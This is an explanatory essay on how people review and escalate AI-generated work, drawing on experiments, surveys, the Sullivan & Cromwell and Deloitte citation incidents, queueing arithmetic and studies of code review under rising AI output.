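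Two diligent reviewers can also fall short of 91%, because they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only about 85%. In the budget memo, the three-year license contract might be one of the hard errors. If neither the manager nor the chief financial officer knows how to treat such a contract, having both of them check it does not help.

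### Experiments on shared checking

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task they share than into one they do alone. Studies found that people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group. Loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what and when a partner is known to be good at the task.

Cymek reviews several experiments in which two people monitored an automated system at the same time. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In simulated chemical plants, people verified fewer of the automation's decisions when they had a partner. In one of those studies, the drop was so large that a pair verified no more decisions than one person working alone.

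The finance manager and the chief financial officer would read the memo one after the other, which seems to work better. But what the second reader knows about the first review matters. In an experiment with documents, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. A chief financial officer who gets a memo from his most careful manager may therefore read it too quickly.

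There is less evidence that the first reviewer relaxes. In a study of ultrasound images of copper parts, inspectors who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as those who worked alone. This suggests that knowing the chief financial officer will read the memo later won't necessarily lead the manager to skim it, although the inspectors had no other work to make time for.

Cymek ran two experiments with images that imitated mammograms and rarely contained a target. In each, about 20 people worked alone and about 40 worked in pairs, with one partner checking the images after the other. Working in pairs didn't make people loaf when the second person couldn't see the first person's marks. People in pairs spent longer on the images and found more targets than those working alone, but they raised more false alarms.

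When the second person could see the marks, they searched for significantly less time than the first but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, the pairs still did better than people working alone. However, there were only about 20 people in each position, so the experiments could have missed a moderate loss of effort.

Results from real hospitals vary more. Some mammography studies found that a second reader detects slightly more cancers, others found no benefit, and in one the false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. A second reviewer usually helps in these experiments, but less than the 91% calculation predicts, and sometimes very little when two people watch the same machine at once.

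### Checking after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also relax when the first inspector is a machine. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robotic arm called Panda had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects it had found.

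The robot, Panda, marked all 72 defects in the first three rounds but missed five of the 24 in the last round. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

The students with the robot searched nearly the whole surface of each board, took their time and said they had tried hard, so time logs and a questionnaire would have shown nothing wrong. The researchers think the students missed defects because they looked at them less attentively.

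Students who checked after the robot were less attentive than students working alone, but together with the robot they still missed fewer defects. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students found an average of 3.3 of the other five, for a total of about 94. Students working alone would have found about 81 if they found all defects at the same rate as those five.

The experiment had no group that worked after a human inspector, so it can't show whether people relax more after a machine than after a colleague. The red marks may also have drawn attention away from unmarked parts of the board, which would reduce detection even in someone trying hard. An AI system that highlights "items needing attention" in the budget memo could distract the manager in the same way.

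### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

Sullivan & Cromwell had two safeguards in place when it filed an emergency motion on April 9, 2026, and both failed. The partner Andrew Dietderich described them nine days later in the firm's letter to the court, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). Lawyers at the firm must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and must independently check everything it produces. The firm also has a general process for reviewing legal citations.

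According to the letter, nobody followed the AI rules when preparing the motion, and the citation review then missed both the invented citations and other errors that appear to have been at least partly manual. The attached list corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion.

This looks like the danger in the calculation above, where each safeguard is weaker because the other exists. But the letter doesn't say who reviewed the citations, how long they spent or whether they assumed that someone had already checked. The firm's spokesperson declined to comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The reviewers may have trusted their colleagues too much or been rushing an emergency filing. The review also missed manual errors, so a special blindness to AI errors can't explain the failure.

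Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, reports that a database of such incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many involve small firms or people representing themselves, who have no second reviewer. The database omits errors that no one caught and filings that lawyers corrected in time, so it can't show how often a second review works.

Dietderich took responsibility in his own name. A court holds the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents, whatever software drafted it. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, some managers blamed ALEX-3, but they could do so only in a questionnaire.

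### When someone can see how much a person relies on AI

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found that having someone watch a person work can backfire when the observer sees how often that person follows AI advice. This is a risk of using observation to make careless reviewers feel more accountable.

Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States to categorize images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would review each person's results, and 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay. One group knew that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. Another group knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.

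When their reliance on AI was visible, workers switched to the AI's answer on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% when it wasn't, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to follow.

The workers had no good reason to hide their reliance on AI. They knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Workers in another group also knew the specialist had been told about their strong track records, but this made no difference.

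Almog asked the workers whether they wanted the firm's public feedback to praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also disclose how much they had used AI. The workers seem to have feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of themselves.

That fear had some basis. When Almog rehired some of the workers and had them rate each other, they penalized three additional uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended only on the accuracy of the person they were paired with.

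The effect of observation on the finance manager might therefore depend on what her boss can see. If he sees only whether her memos turn out to be right, she has a reason to check them well. But if he sees a log of how many AI figures she accepted, she may change some correct ones to look independent. The workers in Almog's study had an AI that gave mostly good advice, so this extra independence hurt their work, though it might have helped with a worse AI.

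A similar worry could discourage escalation. A manager who asks the chief financial officer for a second review shows him that she was unsure, and she may think a confident manager would have decided alone. This is a guess, because Almog's workers couldn't pass an image to anyone else. But it fits Wiles and colleagues' experiment, in which nearly everyone wanted another review when asking was free. Those managers were anonymous participants, with no boss who would learn that they had asked.

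### Reporting errors upward at work

No published study appears to compare how often people escalate AI errors and colleagues' errors in a real workplace. Wiles and colleagues come closest, but the managers in their study reviewed invented documents, and the second reviewer was hypothetical. The Greek teachers could only change a score or leave it. Surveys have asked office workers whether they complain to managers about workslop, but complaining about a colleague's habits is different from escalating a doubt about a particular figure.

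Research on hospitals gives some idea of what such a study might find. Cymek cites interviews about double-checking drug doses in which staff described feeling less responsible, skipping the second check when short of time, and deferring to people with more authority. The staff were describing work with human colleagues, and each of these responses could be different with AI. A nurse who hesitates to challenge a senior doctor might find it easier to question a machine, or harder if the hospital's leaders chose the machine and are proud of it.

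The person who escalates an error also has to explain it. A manager can say who made a colleague's error and perhaps why, but she may not know whether to take an AI error to the chief financial officer, the technology department or the company that sells the system. In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Wiles speculated that managers may blame an AI employee's mistakes on the technology team or on the executives who wanted it. If so, a report could go to someone who can fix the software but does not know that a wrong budget is about to reach the board.

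A company could start with its own records, but simply counting escalations would mislead it. Suppose that in one month an AI system drafts 300 memos, 15 of which contain an error, and staff escalate 12 of those 15. A junior colleague drafts 30 memos, nine of which contain an error, and staff escalate three of those nine. The AI system accounts for four times as many escalations, but staff escalate a smaller share of its memos (4% against 10%) and a larger share of its errors (80% against 33%). Only the share of errors escalated shows how people respond to a mistake, and to calculate it the company has to know about the errors that nobody reported.

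## When a colleague hands over unchecked AI work

In the examples so far, either an AI system or a junior colleague wrote the budget memo. In many offices, people now get drafts from an AI system and send them on under their own names. If the AI gets the license figure wrong and the colleague doesn't check it, he forwards the error. The manager then has to judge both the memo and the person who sent it.

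### Whether the sender checked

The manager usually can't see whether her colleague checked the draft, though a lot depends on it. Suppose one AI draft in five contains an error, and the colleague finds and fixes it 95% of the time if he checks. A memo he checked then has a 1% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for one he merely forwarded. With Lijo's figures, a 15-minute check by the manager saves time on average if the chance of an error is above about 2.7%. If s is the chance that the colleague skipped his check, she should do hers when

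0.20s + 0.01(1 − s) > 0.027

which means when s is above about 9%. She has to be more than 91% sure that he checked the memo before it makes sense to sign it without checking.

The license error is also strong evidence that he didn't check the memo. If she first thought he was as likely to have checked it as not, she should now be about 95% sure he didn't, because unchecked memos are 20 times as likely to contain an error. She then has good reason to check his next memo more carefully, even if a different AI system drafts it.

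He may also be unable to tell her where the $1.2 million came from if he only forwarded the memo. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) examines programmers' online complaints about AI-generated work. These include complaints about people who submit AI-generated code they don't understand well enough to evaluate, and about the burden this puts on reviewers.

### Who pays for the time saved

Lijo's second analyst saved 28 minutes by not checking a draft, and Lijo described that time as borrowed. But the analyst may never have to make up the time, because the errors take up the recipient's time instead. *AI Debt* (2026) also compares unverified AI work to a loan. It creates an obligation to fix the work later, which can grow like interest and often falls on someone other than the person who skipped the check.

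The recipient may also spend more time checking the work than the sender saved by not checking it. The sender has the source documents open and knows what he asked the AI to do, while the recipient has to find the documents and learn what he asked for. If she takes 45 minutes to do a check he could have done in 28, the company loses 17 minutes. If he sends the draft to five department heads and each spends 28 minutes checking it, they spend 140 minutes in total to save him 28.

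### The workslop surveys

The best-known figures on this problem come from *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), published in Harvard Business Review by researchers at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The researchers, who coined the word "workslop", surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in August and September 2025. About 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case.

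One respondent in finance had to decide whether to rewrite a colleague's work, make him rewrite it, or "just call it good enough". The manager with the budget memo has much the same choices. A director in retail checked the information, held meetings with other supervisors about it, and finally redid the work.

The survey also found that 42% of recipients saw the sender as less trustworthy afterward, and 37% saw them as less intelligent. About a third were less willing to work with that person again. Some loss of trust is reasonable, as the calculation above shows.

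Only 34% of people who received unchecked AI work from a colleague told teammates or managers about it. Telling a colleague that his report is unchecked AI work is more awkward than correcting an AI system, especially if he is senior. About 16% of cases came from managers or people above them, whose work an employee can't easily send back.

All these figures depend on what respondents remembered and believed. Nobody timed the repairs or looked at the documents, and recipients may have blamed AI for work that a person did badly without it. The two hours also include time the recipient would have spent on the work anyway. Jacobs, a journalist writing for accountants, reports a BetterUp researcher's estimate that each case took about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had not used AI. The 20-minute figure is more useful for comparing AI-assisted work with a colleague's own, but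 it relies even more on guesswork because respondents had to imagine work they never received.

*Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, gives similar results. The team reports that 38% of 962 American desk workers had received workslop, which took up about 3.4 hours of their time a month. At two hours per case, that is a little under two cases a month. The team also reports that 52.7% had sent workslop, almost the same share as in its earlier survey (53%), so the two samples may overlap, and the later figures are weak independent confirmation.

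### Why people send it

Lockey and Gillespie report that 66% of employees have relied on AI output without evaluating it. The figure comes from a larger study, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers ran it with the consulting firm KPMG and surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Some of the 66% may have used the output only for their own notes, which would have taken up nobody else's time.

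In *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), the BetterUp and Stanford team blame management for workslop. In their survey, 41% of employees said leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. People who admitted sending poor AI work said they did it mainly because they had too much to do. One company president described pressure from the board to "use it everywhere every day" with no clear idea of what for. On this account, people forward weak AI drafts partly to show they are using AI as instructed.

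The article also reports that people who felt competent and in control of AI tools were half as likely to create workslop, and that trust within a team "reduced workslop by 61%". But these are correlations. People who feel in control may be better at using AI, and teams may lose trust because their members send each other workslop.

BetterUp also has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Its chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, is one of the article's three authors. On a page promoting the survey, BetterUp describes the causes as leadership problems and then presents its platform as the solution. This is a reason to want evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

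There is a little evidence that people hand over unchecked AI work because their employers push them to use AI. In a study at Microsoft, one employee wrote that everyone just dumps their work into an AI tool, and added, "I do too, because they tell me to." But mandates and overwork can't be the whole explanation, because Liebscher and colleagues found that people with high trust in AI were more likely to send workslop. Some senders may have thought their work was fine, and they would need to learn to check it even if their employer dropped every mandate.

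### What workers expect of AI and of each other

For that Microsoft study, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), the researchers interviewed 22 employees and drew up a list of 75 qualities from their answers. They then surveyed 1,534 other employees, of whom 732 rated how important the qualities were in a human co-worker and 802 rated the same qualities for AI.

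Both groups wanted skilled, dependable work but differed on how a co-worker should earn trust. Respondents put more weight on AI showing its sources, reasoning and uncertainty, mostly so they could judge its output and catch mistakes. With people, they relied more on experience. One interviewee wanted to hold AI to "a much higher standard of accuracy" but described trusting a colleague who had proved extremely good.

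A forwarded AI draft is risky because the recipient may not treat it as AI work. If a manager has learned over several years that her colleague's figures are right, she may trust the AI's figures just as much when they arrive under his name. She would have checked them if the AI system had sent them directly.

Respondents disagreed about whether AI should own outcomes. Taking genuine ownership was the only one of the 16 qualities related to ability that the researchers called contested, meaning they could be confident that more than 10% of respondents considered it unimportant or even harmful in AI. When respondents explained their ratings of AI on ownership and similar qualities, they said in 59% of the explanations that accountability had to stay with people.

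Yet the average rating for the group of qualities that includes ownership was 3.91 out of 5 for AI, just below "very important". Perhaps supporters took ownership to mean seeing a task through, while objectors took it to mean accepting the blame when the task goes wrong. An AI system could see a task through without accepting the blame, and someone would still have to answer for ALEX-3's mistakes.

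The researchers also asked respondents what they consider good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. They sorted the 991 usable answers by the duties people mentioned, and an answer could count under several duties.

| What the sender should do | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to judge it and answer for it | 21.8% |
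| Avoid leaving the reader to check, shorten or redo it | 18.9% |
| Challenge the AI instead of just accepting its answer | 16.6% |
| Disclose that AI was involved, and how much | 11.9% |
| Make a person accountable for the check and fit it to the stakes | 8.8% |
| Explain what was checked | 4.8% |

People raised these points without being asked, so the 88% who didn't mention disclosure may still care about it. Only 5% rejected the idea that AI use needs special disclosure or argued that people should have to justify not using AI.

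Some employees complained that colleagues had asked them to do checks that made no sense. One had written a document, and a colleague summarized it with AI and then asked the employee whether the summary was correct. A programmer objected to code reviewers who only passed on a generic AI review, which the programmer could have run without them. A second check by an AI system may catch errors, but it doesn't show the recipient that a person has looked at the work.

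The survey shows what people say they want, but they may act differently when they send the work themselves. It also covers only one technology company, where about 11% of those invited responded. People who had recently received a bad AI draft may have been more likely to take part.

### When the label says "please verify"

Fourteen respondents objected to colleagues who send unreviewed AI work with a warning to check it for accuracy. One complained that such colleagues were "subcontracting the work to ME". Choudhuri et al. agree that this kind of warning shifts the sender's duty to check the work onto the reader. The sender has disclosed using AI but has done nothing to make the work more reliable.

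The label is still better than no label for catching errors. The manager can infer from it that her colleague probably skipped the check, which raises the chance of an error to 20% in the example above. Without it, she might assume he had checked and sign a wrong memo. The objection is about fairness and time. A boss who punished people for such labels might get the same unchecked memos without them.

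It can also make sense for the recipient to check some of the work. If the manager negotiated the three-year license contract, she can check the line about it in a minute, while her colleague might need an hour to find and understand the contract. He should then ask her about that line and check the others himself.

A note is more useful if the sender lists what he has already checked. If he writes that he checked 36 of the 40 figures against the ledger but not the four software lines, the recipient can start with those four. Some respondents were happy to receive rough AI work if the sender called it a prototype and explained what he would validate next. They objected to unchecked work that looked finished.

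### Why people hide their use of AI

A sender who follows this advice has to disclose that he used AI, and people may trust him less for it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments and consistently found less trust in people and organizations that disclosed AI use than in those that didn't. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it.

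Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the wording was gentler, such as a statement that a person had reviewed the output. So a colleague who checked every figure in the memo and said so might earn less trust than one who forwarded it unread and didn't mention AI.

Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the sender disclosed it, but the sender may still expect to lose less trust by keeping quiet. Suppose trust in him falls 18 points if he discloses and 30 if he is exposed. His expected loss from keeping quiet is 30 points times the chance that someone finds out, so he loses less by disclosing only if that chance is above 60%, though the manager would prefer to know in every case.

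Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, describe a dilemma in which AI makes people more productive but damages their reputation. PsyPost reports that participants in the studies saw employees who used generative AI as lazier and less competent than those who used other help. The penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI.

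Familiarity with AI may also reduce the penalty. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower for identical code when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. But as Butler and colleagues point out, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI, and only 41% of engineers at the company studied had adopted it.

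This may explain why Butler and colleagues found no penalty among Microsoft's engineers, nearly all of whom use AI to write code. Their experiment was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the one Acar and colleagues found, if the engineers noticed the disclosure. Some did, since they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on work labeled as AI-assisted, compared with 7 of 236 on unlabeled work. The researchers didn't ask the rest whether they had seen the label.

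The penalty may not disappear as AI use spreads. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who used AI frequently. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, though one might expect them to be more used to AI.

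The loss of trust can also affect whether colleagues help each other. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that employees are less willing to help a colleague they see as dependent on AI. This could make errors more likely to go unnoticed, because a junior colleague who can't judge an AI draft needs someone to ask.

### Guessing who used AI

People respond to this pressure by keeping quiet about using AI or disguising AI work. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". *The Fabricated Front* (2026) quotes an office worker who edits AI-written reports before sending them and sometimes adds a grammatical error so colleagues will know a human was involved.

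Recipients look for signs of AI. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, 76 people treated stock phrases and formatting as evidence that nobody had reviewed the work. These signs are not a reliable way to tell whether the figures are right, because a colleague might check all 40 figures without changing the AI's wording, or check none and add a typo. Small imperfections once showed the manager where a person had been unsure, but they are now easy to fake.

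Disclosing AI use might make recipients more careful. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Readers checked the sources least often with no disclosure and most often with the detailed one, which also lowered their trust.

If the same happens in offices, some of the lost trust is useful because it leads the recipient to check. But the sender loses that trust while the company gets most of the benefit, so he has little reason to volunteer the information. The experiment was small, and the readers said in interviews that interest in the topic influenced their checking more than trust did. Interest may matter less for the manager, who has to answer for the budget memo whether it interests her or not.

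### Deloitte Australia's report

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report contained three academic references that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). The department was a client that had paid for work it expected to be reliable.

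*Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how an outside researcher reported the problem. Correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations shows that a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns about a significant number of errors. The department forwarded the enquiry to Deloitte and asked for a response by the end of that day. As with the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, an outsider found errors that the firm had let through.

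The department put a corrected version on its website in early October, without publicity and just before a long weekend. The new version had a rewritten reference list and removed more than a dozen references and footnotes that pointed to nothing. Deloitte sent the department an apology letter on October 14 (Deloitte, 2025). CFO Dive puts the refund at just over A$97,000, about 22% of the original A$440,000 contract price.

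Public cases like these can't show how often unchecked AI work reaches clients, and neither can the database of court filings. Fake references are also among the easiest errors to prove, since anyone can look for the cited work and fail to find it. A wrong assumption in the analysis would have been much harder for an outsider to spot.

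## What checking does to the speed of the workflow

A firm that checks every AI draft is less likely to deliver a report like Deloitte's, but it gives up some of the time AI saves. How much it gives up depends on how long each check takes and how long drafts wait for someone to check them.

### The break-even for one task

Using an AI system for a task saves time on average when

prompting time + checking time + chance of an error × repair time < time to do it by hand

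Suppose the colleague who prepares the budget memo would need 60 minutes to write it himself. With AI, he spends 10 minutes on the prompt and 20 on checking the draft. Three drafts in ten contain an error, which takes 40 minutes to repair. On average, a memo takes him

10 + 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 42 minutes

so he saves 18 minutes. He would break even if three drafts in four were wrong, or if the check took 38 minutes.

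Checking takes him more time overall than repairs do, because he checks every draft but repairs only some. An AI system that never made a mistake would save him another 12 minutes per memo on average, but he would still spend 20 minutes checking each one until he trusted the system enough to stop. Seven memos in ten take him 30 minutes, and the other three take 70, which is longer than writing them by hand.

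The formula assumes that he finds every error. If he misses one in 20, and each missed error wastes 600 minutes of people's time, as in Lijo's example, the average total time per memo rises to about 50 minutes. Memos he writes by hand contain errors too, so a fair comparison would add the time lost to missed errors to both sides.

### What escalation adds to a manager's day

Now suppose he escalates one draft in five to the manager, who spends 15 minutes on each. This adds three minutes to the average memo, for a total of 45 minutes, so the AI still saves time.

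But the manager gets escalations from her whole team. Five people who write memos for eight hours a day finish 40 by hand, or about 57 with AI drafts at 42 minutes each. If they used to escalate one handwritten memo in ten, she spent an hour a day on escalations. With AI drafts, she spends nearly three hours. Even if the escalation rate had stayed at one in ten, the extra memos would have added about 25 minutes to her day.

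If her team escalated 46% of its drafts, about as often as managers did in Wiles and colleagues' experiment when the choice had stakes, she would need more than six hours a day. The team still gains, since it produces 17 more memos for two to six extra hours of her time. But she is one person with other work, so memos start to wait for her.

### How a queue forms

In the simplest model of a queue, the average time an item spends in review, including waiting, is

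time in review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates measured in items per day. For a reviewer who can handle ten items a day, this gives:

| Items arriving per day | Average time in review | Average number of items in review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |

When a reviewer's load rises from eight items a day to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, each item takes four times as long to get through review. Work arrives unevenly, and a reviewer who averages five items a day has time to catch up after a busy day. At an average of 9.5, she has almost no spare time, so a single busy day can delay work for weeks.

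The formula assumes that items arrive at random and that one reviewer takes them in order. It also assumes that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took the same time, an item arriving at a rate of 9.5 a day would spend about one day in review instead of two days. The formula holds only while arrivals stay below capacity. If 12 items arrive each day, the backlog grows by two a day, and after 20 working days a new item has to wait four days before review.

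Errors also delay memos that don't contain any. Suppose a manager can review ten memos a day and receives eight. If one in eight has an error that doubles its review time, her average review takes only 12.5% longer, but her capacity falls to 8.9 memos a day. The average time from a memo's arrival to the end of its review rises from half a day to 1.1 days, and most of the extra delay falls on correct memos waiting behind ones with errors.

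Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the basic limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Beyond this limit, either some items go without review or each one gets a less thorough review. The queue formula adds that long delays begin well before the limit, so reviewers have a reason to cut corners while they can, in principle, still keep up.

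### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before the author merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

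The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The researchers estimated AI's contribution by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues in the same months as a control. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

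The company also had more developers by then, and its total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the early 2025 level. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
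| Only a human approval, without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People didn't review less in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those periods, the number with a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

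The pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored also took 22% longer overall, and about 20% longer from the first human review until someone merged or closed them. These figures compare pull requests by the same developer in the same month and adjust for size. Developers spent slightly less time writing the AI-authored ones but waited about 15% longer for a first review.

Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-authored pull requests but did not send them back for more rounds of changes. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with the code, not that authors had more to fix. But AI-authored changes may also have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture, so the 20% is a correlation, not a measured effect of AI.

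Much of this would not have shown up in the company's overall speed figures. The 90th-percentile time to finish a pull request rose to a peak of about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. But for pull requests with a commented human review, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved mainly because a smaller share of pull requests went through the slow queue.

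This company is a favorable case for AI because it paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new projects. AI raised output by an estimated 44% in its newer code and 12% in its older code, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. A typical firm might therefore see less growth in output and a smaller backlog.

### What a flat revert rate means

Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at this company at the end of the period than at the start. That share might have risen if less human review had let more bad code through.

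This is good evidence that quality did not collapse. If reviewers had begun carelessly approving changes that immediately broke the product, developers would have had to revert a larger share of all changes. But a revert happens only when someone notices a problem and decides to remove the whole change. Developers often write a fix instead, and a security hole or needlessly complicated code can go unnoticed for months.

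At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened an estimated 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones. In the week after developers merged a change, bug fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common if the change was AI-authored, but new features were also 4.8 points more common. The developers seem to have been busier in general rather than with bug fixes in particular.

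A flat rate also allows the number of errors to grow, because the rate applies to a larger volume. The number that get through is

errors let through = V × p × (1 − d)

where V is the volume, p is the share of items with an error, and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Naito gives the example of an agency that gets three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. It then makes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times as many harmful approvals. If 100 applications used to produce two harmful approvals, 300 now produce three.

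If the larger volume also makes reviewers less careful, even more harmful approvals get through. Suppose the two harmful approvals came from ten bad applications, of which reviewers caught eight. With 300 applications, 15 are bad, and reviewers who catch only 70% of them let through 4.5. At the software company, where volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the share of changes with an uncaught error would have to fall by more than two-thirds to keep the total from rising.

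Whether the total number of errors or the error rate matters more depends on the work. Each approval in Naito's example is half as risky as before, and the 200 extra applications may include useful medicines. Naito applies the argument only to fields such as patent examination and court filings, where errors can do severe harm and anyone can submit more work. If an office writes three times as many budget memos, each with half the risk of an error, the reader of any one memo is better off, but the people who deal with the errors have 50% more work.

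If the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, hiring enough reviewers to double capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). This calculation uses assumed growth rates, and Naito did not measure how fast any institution's load is growing.

### Other records of code review

Other 2026 studies of code review agree that volume has put reviewers under pressure, but their findings on the review of AI code differ. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase.

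One possible reason is that He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer. If AI changes in the larger dataset tended to be longer, or came from people who knew the project less well, that alone could have added rounds. Extra rounds also don't have to cause much delay, since an AI agent can answer a comment within minutes.

Reviewers in open-source AI projects seem to be giving each line of code less attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared the first quarter of 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026 at 224 organizations. In the later period, pull requests with detectable AI use received 36% as many reviewer comments per thousand lines as pull requests had in early 2024, and other pull requests received 46% as many.

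The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code over the same period. If total code grew by a similar proportion, reviewers wrote at least as many comments as before, but on almost three times as much code. AI code can be wordier, so fewer comments per line don't necessarily mean fewer comments per idea.

The share of pull requests with any human review was more stable. It stayed at about 80% for those with no detectable AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with AI use, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted contributors equally. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests in a quarter. The share of their pull requests that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30%.

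Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend in a sample of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests. Developers may have merged agents' work unchecked while it was new, then begun to review it as they review people's work.

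Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Similarly, a colleague who prompts an AI system for a budget memo and reads the draft before sending it has checked the memo but hasn't provided a second opinion.

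Agarwal and colleagues also found that developers merged agents' pull requests several times faster than humans' pull requests, whereas AI-authored changes were slower at the company in He and colleagues' study. Again, the difference may come from what each study compared. Across public projects, agents may do more of the small, routine jobs, and many of their changes had no independent reviewer to wait for.

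Developers mostly say that code review has become harder to keep up with. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up was harder and 22% said it was easier. More of them also reported feeling pressure to review faster (42% against 13% who felt less) and falling short of the thoroughness they wanted (47% against 19%). One interviewee said that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review."

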